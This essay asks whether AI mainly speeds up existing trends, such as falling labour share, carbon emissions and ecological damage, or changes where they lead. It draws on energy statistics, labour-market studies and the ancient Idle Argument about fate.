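# AI as an accelerator of existing social and ecological trends, and whether the outcome is already fixed

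## The claim that AI speeds up what was already under way

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Much of the worry about AI concerns new dangers, but some writers argue that it mainly speeds up changes that were already under way: environmental damage, the loss of paid work, the concentration of power and shifts in values between generations. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treats most complaints about AI as complaints about a future that AI may only bring sooner.

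If these writers are right, AI's effect depends largely on whether the trends were always going to end where people fear. If they were, a faster pace only brings that ending sooner, but if the ending was uncertain, a faster pace may change it.

### Wages and emissions

The labour share is the fraction of a country's income that reaches workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, rent and interest. In the United States, the labour share stayed around 63 percent through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s, according to the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026). It has since reached a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The fall therefore began about two decades before the chatbots and software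 agents that people now blame for it. The acceleration claim is that AI makes the labour share fall faster by letting firms produce more without hiring more.

There is better evidence that the trend was already under way than that AI is speeding it up. The New York Fed economists compared the drop since the pandemic with earlier ones and found that it followed the same pattern over the business cycle and again came from declines within industries, not from output shifting between them. They saw little evidence that this episode would turn out differently. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) likewise places the record low before the AI boom. These findings don't rule out a faster fall later.

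A falling labour share also does not necessarily mean falling wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) models a competitive economy and finds that when the labour share is above a certain level, further automation lowers the share but raises the average wage, because output grows by more than enough to offset the smaller share. Even so, pay may drop in some sectors, and inequality grows because few people own much capital.

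The ecological example is carbon dioxide, which accumulates in the air. Power stations, vehicles and factories were emitting it long before anyone built a data centre for AI. Data centres add to these emissions wherever their electricity comes from fossil fuels. Suppose (the dates are invented) that the world would have passed some level of warming in 2050, and the extra demand for electricity brings this forward to 2048. People then experience the same heat two years earlier. If AI also helps to cut emissions elsewhere, the date becomes later again.

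### Whose feared outcomes

A society can survive lower pay and a hotter climate. The gravest fear in this literature is of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove, but not a war from which civilisation recovers, however many people it kills.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares the standard definitions of existential risk, which come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, while Ord's covers only humanity. Ord has described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh drops that condition because it would exclude by definition the possibility that many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses permanently.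 She seems right to do so, since how a catastrophe comes about is a question of fact that a definition should not settle in advance.

Kasirzadeh describes a rift between two research communities, one concerned with existential risk from AI and the other with its social risks. Bostrom, Ord and others who write on existential risk often subscribe to longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to the far future. Researchers on social risks study discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, job losses and energy use, and some find longtermism objectionable or irrelevant. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about existential risk, he said in an interview that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who is known for her work on AI ethics. The acceleration claim applies to both sets of concerns because it concerns how fast trends move rather than which is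 worst.

Not everyone fears the same trend. The news site GDN Online points out that when the labour share falls, more of the gains from productivity go to business owners and shareholders, some of whom may not be worried by the fall.

### A curve shifted left and a curve that ends elsewhere

A trajectory is the course that a society or an ecosystem follows over time, measured by something such as the labour share, tonnes of carbon dioxide or the yearly risk of collapse. A speed-up is faster movement along a course that the society would have followed anyway, while a redirection changes where the course leads.

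Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, a chapter of the volume *Essays on longtermism* (2025), gives the mathematics. His vertical axis is the value of humanity's situation at each moment, but the geometry works for any quantity. Let x(t) be the default course, the one without the change in question. If AI brings everything forward by d years, the new course is

x\*(t) = x(t + d),

which is the old line shifted d years to the left. The line still reaches every height it would have reached, only sooner. Ord calls this an "advancement" and keeps "speed-up" for a permanently faster pace,

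x\*(t) = x(γt), with γ greater than 1.

If AI speeds up a society's development by a constant factor of γ = 1.01, the society achieves in 100 years what would have taken it 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Its lead over the slower course grows from 1 year to 10, but events still happen in the same order.

Shifting a trend in time or compressing it cannot reproduce a change in its direction. Suppose the labour share was heading for 45 percent in 2050 and would have stayed there. If AI brings it to 45 percent by 2035, AI has sped up the trend. If AI brings it to 20 percent, AI has redirected the trend, because the share would never otherwise have reached that level. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise does not count bringing about something "that would have happened anyway a bit later" as changing the trajectory.

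The test is hard to apply because nobody observes the default course, but history contains some hints. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord infers that whoever started it first probably only changed when it began. The phonetic alphabet arose once, which makes it a better candidate for something that might not have happened. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, raise the same issue about AI in science. Human scientists would have reached some of AI's discoveries in time, but others may have been out of reach for practical purposes. Their example is protein folding, the problem of how a protein takes its shape. The space of hypotheses had been too large for people to search, and the AI system AlphaFold 2 made breakthrough progress.

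Whether AI speeds up a trend or redirects it also depends on which trend one measures. A vaccine that arrives a year early speeds up the growth of medical knowledge, but if a pandemic strikes during that year, the vaccine redirects the trend in deaths. Clarke and Whittlestone allow for this when they say that merely hastening a breakthrough could have very long-lasting effects if the breakthrough averts a large threat.

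Another difficulty is that AI does not speed everything up equally. Ord's clean shift to the left is an idealisation in which technology, institutions and morals all advance together. Suppose instead that emissions run two years ahead of schedule while the laws that limit them do not. The world would then be in a combination of circumstances that would never have occurred on the default course, so AI would have changed its direction to some degree as well as its speed.

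### Three separate questions

Anyone who says that AI is hurrying the world towards disaster has answered three questions, perhaps without noticing:

1. Does AI hasten the trend?
2. Does the harm arrive incrementally, through many small changes of which none is decisive, or sharply, through a sudden change that is large compared with what came before?
3. Is the outcome fixed, meaning that it would come about under every choice people could realistically make, or contingent, meaning that some realistic choice or event would change it?

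It is tempting to run the last two together. A slow decline feels inevitable, and a sudden disaster feels like an accident that somebody could have prevented. But consider the eruption of a supervolcano, which Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), another piece by Ord, lists among the ways in which an outside cause could end humanity's story. The eruption would be sharp, and as things stand it is fixed, since nobody has a means of stopping one. (How many people survive it is another matter, and depends on what they have stored and planned.)

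The decline in the American labour share, by contrast, looks both incremental and contingent. The share fell over two decades, with a steeper drop in the financial crisis of 2008. GDN Online attributes the long decline to the weakening of organised labour and the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs overseas, with automation and potentially AI as more recent influences. No single one of these was decisive, but governments write labour law and trade rules and could have written them differently. Other pressures might have produced the same fall under any laws, but the slowness of the decline does not show that they would have.

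Whether AI hastens an outcome is a separate question from whether the outcome is sudden or fixed. AI cannot make a volcano erupt sooner. But Clarke and Whittlestone argue that it could bring a nuclear war closer, for instance by making it easier to find and destroy launch sites that used to be secure. Such a war would be sudden, but it is not inevitable. Some fixed outcomes could also come sooner. Ord imagines a technology so destructive that extinction inevitably follows soon after its discovery. If research were bound to discover it, faster research would bring extinction sooner without making it more certain.

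Saying that a trend would have continued "anyway" means that it would have continued without AI, if other things went as expected. This is a much weaker claim than saying it would have continued whatever people did. For example, a country's emissions may be set to rise with or without AI, but a carbon tax could still bring them down.

### Three meanings of "already determined"

People who think an outcome is fixed often say that it is "already determined." This can mean that the outcome has prior causes, is fated, or is locked in, and an argument for one of these is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

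The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. On this view, human decisions are fixed too, and they also help cause what happens next.

A fated outcome will happen no matter what anyone does. The same encyclopedia entry traces this idea to the will of the gods, or to some purpose built into the universe, and distinguishes it from determinism, since a world could run entirely on causal laws without anything in it being fated. Modern versions seldom mention gods and are based instead on the idea that many routes lead to the same outcome, so that if one company or country holds back, another goes ahead. The start-up Mechanize has argued along these lines that the path of technology is largely settled.

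An outcome is locked in when people could still reverse it, but only by making sacrifices they are very unlikely to accept. Lock-in is a matter of degree and can change over time. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the Collingridge dilemma, a standard problem in the governance of technology. A technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to shape, and by the time they are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. A city that has grown up around the car is partly locked in, though it could have developed differently.

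Prediction is different from all of these. A forecast that emissions will rise may be reliable because we can also reliably predict that nobody will do much to stop them.

### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers already knew how easily a belief in causes turns into a belief in fate. Their test case was the Idle Argument, which Cicero, in *de Fato*, a dialogue set in 44 BC, reports under its Greek name, *argos logos*. It concerns a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor:

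1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this reasoning would do nothing their whole life. The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. He believed in fate himself, so he could not simply deny the third step.

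Chrysippus distinguished two kinds of fated event. Some are simple, such as "Socrates shall die this day", which is fated whatever Socrates does. Others are "confatal", or fated jointly with what brings them about. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with his wife". Likewise, an athlete fated to compete at Olympia needs an opponent. Recovery is also confatal, since the patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. The opening premise is then false, because the patient would not have recovered without the doctor.

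The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* calls the reply "exactly right" against the Idle Argument as it stands, but allows that fatalism may still undermine the idea that deliberation is rational, even though the Idle Argument fails to show that it does. The ancient critic Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, raised a different objection, that if prior causes bind everything together, nothing is in our power, whether or not the doctor comes.

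The value of a faster or slower pace depends on whether the outcome would still come if people acted otherwise, not on settling Carneades' worry about freedom. The existence of causes leaves that question open. Suppose haste leads to collapse and patience avoids it. The pace then determines whether collapse happens, even though whichever course people take has causes going all the way back. The claim that "the labour share will fall whatever parliament does" repeats the Idle Argument unless somebody shows that the fall would come regardless of what people do, like the day of Socrates' death, rather than depending on their actions, like the patient's recovery.

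If the outcome is fated in that strict sense, it comes whatever people choose, so a speed-up can change only when it comes and what happens on the way. With lock-in, the effect of a speed-up depends on timing. Once reversing course would require more than anyone is willing to give up, the situation is practically the same as fate. Before that point people can still change course, but a speed-up can shorten this period so much that it ends before they understand what they are choosing.

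## How AI speeds up environmental damage, and how it could slow it

Environmental damage is the easiest of these trends to check, because people already measure much of it in tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuels will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. But it still sees the world heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to Evans's *‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (2026).

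Emissions are therefore currently on course to stay nearly flat. A fairly small change could make them rise or fall, and AI increases them in some ways and reduces them in others.

### What data centres use

Companies train and run AI systems in data centres, buildings full of computers that also handle email, video and online shopping. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7 percent. The IEA expects their share to reach about 3 percent by 2030.

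Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 percent in 2025, and in the centres that specialise in AI it rose by 50 percent. But the 17 percent rise came to only about 70 TWh, roughly a twelfth of the increase in world demand, which grew by around 3 percent, or more than 800 TWh. Buildings as a whole made up nearly 45 percent of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That category includes data centres, but also air conditioners, heat pumps and household appliances.

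The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions that year. That amount is about 0.9 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2026.

These world averages hide problems in particular countries and companies. Some American developers, tired of waiting for a grid connection, are building their own gas-fired power stations, and the IEA thinks such plants may supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Because a data centre's load swings sharply and its power supply cannot be interrupted, developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they would otherwise need. A gas plant can run for decades, so one built to avoid a two-year wait may still be producing emissions long after the wait would have ended. Company totals have risen too. *The Systemic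 Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51 percent above their 2019 level, despite better efficiency and more renewable power.

Water use is harder to measure. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, power stations use it to generate their electricity, and chip factories need very pure water. Sainte-Marie, Simmet and Terrier (2026) complain in *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* that operators rarely disclose how their cooling works. They add that the popular figures for water per chatbot query apply only to one kind of query on one system.

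Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much water data centres evaporate for cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. If every data centre in the world had removed all its heat this way in 2025, together they would have evaporated about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water. That is less than 0.02 percent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water people withdraw each year, though it excludes water used by power stations and chip factories. A large data centre could still harm a dry town, since the damage depends on how much water the local river or aquifer can spare.

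No one can estimate even a rough upper limit on AI's use of materials, because companies seldom say how many processors they run or how long they keep them. AI hardware needs copper, rare earths and many other metals, and its frequent replacement creates electronic waste. Some of these metals are already scarce. Sainte-Marie and colleagues cite an IEA baseline for 2035 in which supply falls short of demand by 32 percent for lithium, 26 percent for cobalt and 25 percent for copper. Most of that demand is unrelated to AI, but AI adds to the competition for these metals.

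### When efficiency raises the total

The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, according to the IEA, but AI's total energy use keeps rising. The usual explanation is the rebound effect, in which people use more of a resource when using it becomes cheaper or more efficient.

Suppose a service performs 100 tasks a day at one unit of energy each, so it uses 100 units. Engineers then halve the energy per task. If people went on doing 100 tasks, the service would use 50 units. But the tasks are now cheaper, and people do 300 of them:

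300 tasks × 0.5 units = 150 units.

Energy per task has halved, but use has tripled, so total energy use has risen by half. The engineers expected energy use to fall from 100 units to 50, but it rose to 150. Economists would call this a 200 percent rebound, because the extra use took 100 units, twice the expected saving. Any rebound above 100 percent raises total energy use. This is called Jevons's paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

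AI's recent record looks much like this example. Over one year, major providers reported that their active users tripled, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent, so energy per user roughly halved. This comparison is loose because the electricity also covers the training of new models. Energy per user fell much less than energy per task because people moved on to heavier tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

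Not all of this growth is rebound, though. Many people started using AI because it could do new things, and they might have done so even if each task still cost as much as before. To measure the rebound, we would need to know how much people would have used AI at the old cost, which nobody observed.

### Cheaper production

AI can also make other goods cheaper. If a firm designs, markets and ships its products with less labour, its prices may fall or its owners may grow richer, and customers or owners then spend the extra money on flights, larger houses or more of the same products. This is rebound across a whole economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, observe that when a factory becomes more efficient, "we don't just bank the savings."

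To estimate the size of this effect, the IEA worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to model how much AI might raise productivity, task by task, and how much energy the extra output would need. In the model, world energy demand in 2035 is 1 to 4 percent higher than it would be without the AI boost. The increase is modest because the growth occurs mainly in rich countries and in office work, where extra output takes relatively little energy. Still, the low end of the range is comparable to all the energy data centres will use in 2030, and the high end is several times larger, so the indirect effect may easily matter more than the data centres themselves.

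It could also be much bigger than the IEA's range. O'Neill and colleagues compare forecasts that range from a marginal gain in world output to explosive growth, in which AI does most human work and speeds up its own development. Under explosive growth, they expect the scale of economic activity to far outweigh any improvement in efficiency. An estimate based on today's tasks cannot rule out such growth.

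### Finding more oil, gas and metal

Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and keep wells running. If this lowers the cost of producing a barrel, deposits that were not worth drilling become profitable, and cheaper fuel encourages people to burn more of it, so more efficient wells can lead to higher emissions elsewhere. Schön and colleagues made oil and gas one of their three case studies because it features prominently in earlier research.

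The extra fuel is difficult to count, because geologists might have found the same field a few years later without AI, and its oil partly displaces oil from other fields. But if AI raised the burning of fossil fuels by just 1% through cheaper extraction, it would do more damage to the climate that way than by using electricity. One percent of the world's fossil emissions in 2026 is 382 million tonnes, more than the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035.

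Mining is a more mixed case, because using AI to find ore faster may help the climate while harming the places where the ore is mined. A new copper or lithium mine can ruin a landscape and pollute its water, and faster exploration brings that damage forward. But batteries, electric motors and power lines need the same metals, and the projected shortages could delay the replacement of fossil fuels.

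### Savings in energy, materials and research time

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, equal to 3 percent of the energy that reaches final users worldwide. Thirteen exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres will use in 2030. Factories could use AI to adjust their processes minute by minute, which the IEA thinks could cut energy costs in heavy industry by 3 to 10 percentage points. Grid operators could use AI to predict failures, forecast wind and sunshine better, and carry more power on existing lines.

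The IEA treats this potential as highly conditional. Energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Much equipment cannot exchange data, and only a tenth of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that open up electricity data. Evidence on what digital tools have achieved so far is also discouraging. Sainte-Marie and colleagues report on a study of nine uses of digital technology by the French environment agency ADEME and its partners. The researchers found net carbon savings, but these were modest compared with the emissions of the industries concerned, and some of the tools saved carbon but used more minerals. ADEME warns against generalising from so few cases.

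AI can also save materials. A design program that finds a lighter shape for a part saves metal each time a factory makes that part, and specialised AI models can do many jobs with less hardware than a large general one. But if the lighter parts are also cheaper, the factory may sell more of them and so save less metal overall.

AI's largest emissions savings could come from speeding up research, but these are also the hardest to forecast. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that AI brings forward by five years a way of making cement that cuts emissions by a billion tonnes a year. That would keep 5 billion tonnes out of the air, as much as data centres would emit in 14 years at their projected 2035 rate. Because carbon dioxide accumulates, the final temperature would be lower than if the same technology had arrived five years later.

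However, the discovery must first be put into use outside the laboratory. Sainte-Marie and colleagues point out that a nuclear power station runs for about 50 years and that the average tractor is 28 years old. Cutting research time from ten years to two would leave most of the wait in place if owners kept replacing their equipment at the same pace.

### Adding up the effects on emissions

To combine these effects, energy researchers use the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya. It splits carbon dioxide emissions into four factors:

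emissions = population × income per head × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy.

The identity is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except emissions. It is useful because each factor responds to different causes. AI-driven growth raises income per head. Energy savings in factories and buildings lower energy intensity (energy per unit of income), and solar panels lower carbon intensity (carbon per unit of energy). For small changes, the yearly growth rate of emissions is roughly the sum of the factors' growth rates.

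The rates in this example are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Yearly change | Without AI | With AI | With AI and cleaner energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (population × income per head) | +3% | +4% | +4% |
| Energy intensity | −2% | −2.5% | −2.5% |
| Carbon intensity | −1% | −1% | −2% |
| Emissions | about 0 | about +0.5% | about −0.5% |

Without AI, growth and the two improvements cancel out, so emissions stay flat. AI then adds one percentage point to annual growth but only half a point to the annual fall in energy intensity, so emissions rise by about 0.5 percent a year, even though every product takes less energy than it would without AI. After twenty years, annual emissions are nearly a tenth higher than on the default course. In the last column, AI also speeds up the clean-up of the energy supply by one point a year, and emissions fall.

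AI lowers emissions, compared with a world without it, when the extra decline it causes in energy intensity and carbon intensity combined exceeds the extra growth it causes in output. Emissions could still rise over time even if AI makes them lower than they would have been, or fall even if AI makes them higher.

The IEA's estimates suggest that AI's upward and downward effects on energy use would nearly cancel out. Economic growth from AI would add 1 to 4 percent to energy demand in 2035, and savings could cut about 3 percent if companies adopt all the documented uses. The net effect would be between a 2 percent decrease and a 1 percent increase, before adding new demand from data centres, which is roughly another 0.4 percent by 2030. This calculation is crude, since the IEA did not design the two estimates to be combined and rebound may shrink the savings. But if AI's effect on energy use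 is anywhere near this small, its effect on emissions depends mostly on how clean the energy is. Consistent with this, the IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than an AI growth boost would.

### Damage that spreads through other systems

The Kaya identity covers only carbon dioxide. It leaves out soil, species and rivers, and how a technology changes what people can do later. Schön and colleagues try to describe this wider damage in an expert assessment for Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, with funding from the federal research ministry. They define AI's systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from building AI into economies and infrastructure, rather than from the resources AI itself uses. These harms spread across sectors and feed back on themselves, and some may be irreversible.

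The framework has three levels. The first is structural conditions: a few firms hold most of the power, governments regulate them weakly, markets reward growth, and outsiders cannot see how the systems work. These conditions feed the second level, amplification mechanisms, which include the rebound effect and path dependency, where early choices make later ones harder to change. The third level is the resulting observable impacts, including resource depletion, toxic waste and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge.

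To take an example from farming, another of their case studies, suppose a few companies sell AI systems that advise farmers on how to maximise this year's yield. Farmers who follow the advice buy machines that work with the system and plant the crops it handles best. After some years the soil is poorer and the people who knew other ways to farm that land have retired, so a farmer who wants to stop using the system has less to go back to. The electricity the system used is trivial by comparison.

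The framework is more useful for deciding where an auditor should look than for judging how bad things are. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each case study, whose answers they present as illustrations. They also set out to study risks, so they say little about benefits. Based on their diagnosis, they want developers to assess a large model's systemic effects before releasing it, and they want independent checks to replace companies' own environmental reporting.

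### The argument that AI amplifies an economy already using too much

Some writers argue that AI will make environmental damage worse whatever its designers intend, because of the economy it serves. O'Neill and colleagues note that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, which are limits scientists have proposed for safe use of the Earth. On this view, making such an economy more capable only helps it overshoot those limits faster.

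Lent's argument in *AI and Ecocivilization* rests on what he calls Windigo's Law, after a mythical monster that grows hungrier as it eats: "Capital will never cease to exploit any new opportunity". Entrepreneurs need investors, who fund ideas that promise a profit, and success then brings pressure to earn more and stay ahead of competitors. Lent doesn't expect efficiency to solve the problem, because under global capitalism firms use every technical improvement to produce more. He claims that this has held for virtually every material efficiency improvement studied over fifty years. He concludes that AI amplifies all the forces behind ecological decline.

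Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes on catastrophic risk, starts from goals rather than capital. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, who compares AI's effect on the economy to pressing the "turbo button" in a video game, he argues that people are good at achieving goals but much worse at choosing goals wide enough to include everything that matters. An agency that has to feed the hungry will measure its success by how many people it feeds. It may feed them using fertilisers that create dead zones in the ocean and pesticides that kill pollinators, without anyone there meaning harm. As people get better at reaching narrow goals, they do more harm to whatever those goals leave out.

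Schmachtenberger adds that restraint fails because a technology that gives an advantage becomes compulsory for anyone who has to compete with its users. Some cultures may have refused the plough because they did not want to whip an ox all day, but those that adopted it grew more food, supported larger populations, and won the wars. He calls rejecting technology naive, since those who refuse it lose any influence over what follows.

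In *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, Rehak (2024) raises a similar doubt about the green uses of AI, arguing that it makes no sense to move faster "when heading the wrong way." A city can ask an AI system to optimise its traffic only after it has decided whether to favour cars, bicycles, clean air or short journeys. That decision is political, and as long as the city makes it in the old way, better optimisation will produce more of the same result.

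### The case for a faster green transition

The best reply accepts much of this account of how economies work but disputes where they are heading. If capital exploits every opportunity, it will also exploit cheap clean energy, and it has begun to. Solar power supplied more than a quarter of the growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*, the first time a modern renewable source had contributed the most. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before, and the Global Carbon Project finds countries on every continent whose emissions are falling while their economies grow. If AI accelerates trends already under way, it would also accelerate the growth of clean energy and the slowdown in emissions.

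These figures count against Lent's law as he states it. If efficiency and innovation always led to more damage, emissions could not fall in a growing economy. His claim is stronger for materials, which his evidence was about. Electricity can come from the sun instead of coal, so a rebound in the use of clean electricity adds little to warming. Topsoil and rainforests have no comparable substitute. It is quite possible that AI will help slow warming while speeding up the loss of other things that a growing economy uses up.

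The climate part of the case also has weaknesses. The fall in fossil emissions in 2026 is partly due to a war that disrupted oil supplies, and the Global Carbon Project's researchers do not think clean energy is growing fast enough yet to guarantee a lasting decline. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which over 80 percent of studies portrayed AI's effects on the environment as positive, but most of those studies looked at AI solving a single problem and left out its effects on the wider economy. Such a study can show that a tool saves energy in a building, but not that it reduces the world's total energy use.

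A limit on total use would make the savings last, and O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use to contain the rebound. In the earlier example, if the service may use only 100 units of energy a day, halving the energy per task lets people do 200 tasks but not 300. Under a cap on carbon, more efficient AI and cheaper batteries no longer risk raising emissions, and they make the cap easier to keep, which may persuade a government to tighten it. Delay still does harm even then, since every further tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming and may bring climate tipping points closer.

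Competition between countries has lately begun to discourage fossil fuel use, even though Schmachtenberger's plough example suggests that a country that caps its own energy use may lose out to one that does not. The conflict around the Strait of Hormuz set off what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, and Evans reports that many governments now treat electrification as a way to depend less on imported fuel. Countries at the United Nations climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 failed to adopt a goal of 35 percent electrification by 2035, but Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, says the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification.

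## How AI speeds up trends in work, wealth and public knowledge

AI's effect on jobs is harder to measure than a data centre's electricity use, because nobody records the jobs a firm decided not to advertise. To show that AI has sped up a trend in work, wealth or public knowledge, researchers must estimate where the trend was heading without AI. Hanson's suggestion that AI may only make wages fall and values change sooner than they otherwise would also depends on such an estimate.

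### Estimating the course without AI

The simplest way to test whether AI has sped up a trend is to extend the old trend and see whether new figures depart from it, but the answer depends on where the trend begins. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that America's labour share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 and has since fallen by about 11 points to a record low. If that average decline of about 0.4 points a year is extended, further falls at the same rate are expected. But *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share staying mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Measured from that year, the trend is a plateau followed by a sudden drop in the AI years.

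Most studies of jobs instead compare two groups of occupations, one more exposed to AI than the other. Researchers usually measure exposure by estimating how many of an occupation's tasks a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) could help a worker finish in half the time. Computer jobs score high and construction jobs score low. The researchers then compare how employment in the two groups changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Because they look at the difference between the groups, a recession that hits both equally doesn't affect the result.

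The best-known result comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in occupations more exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had also risen 10 percent.

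That figure measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together. They may already have been diverging, or something else may have hit exposed jobs at about the same time, such as higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic hiring boom. AI may also affect the comparison group. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer becomes an electrician, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap overstates the number of jobs lost. Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, which may differ from what employers use it for.

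*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) shows that timing can be a misleading guide to AI's effect on jobs. The study used monthly claims for unemployment insurance to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually face a much lower risk than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. ChatGPT's release seems to have a large effect when the model leaves out interest rates, but the effect disappears when it includes them.

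Unemployment insurance claims don't include graduates who never found a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence that young workers in jobs exposed to AI continued to fall behind afterwards. They used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with their peers. The employment gap among young workers had widened from 15 percent a year earlier,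 and it came from firms hiring fewer of them rather than from dismissals. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them, but not where they mostly worked on it with Claude. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimated gap almost unchanged.

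The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the fall but probably not all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since dropped by about 30. The first 13 points of that drop only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came after November 2022 and left relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

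Education is harder to account for. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap, from 18 percent to 9. This adjustment correctly removes a rival cause if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it also removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces what universities teach. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed jobs fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP payroll records but by only 2 in a large government survey, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services.

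*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also finds a decline, using American records that match workers to employers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, counted state by state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Hiring dropped immediately. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the decline.

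Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether such a decline is unusual. They compared young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others, and found that young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16 percent. The same calculation gives 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, so a gap of this size can occur without AI. But older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those recessions, and Meng and Chen found nothing close to the recent gap in ordinary times since 2004.

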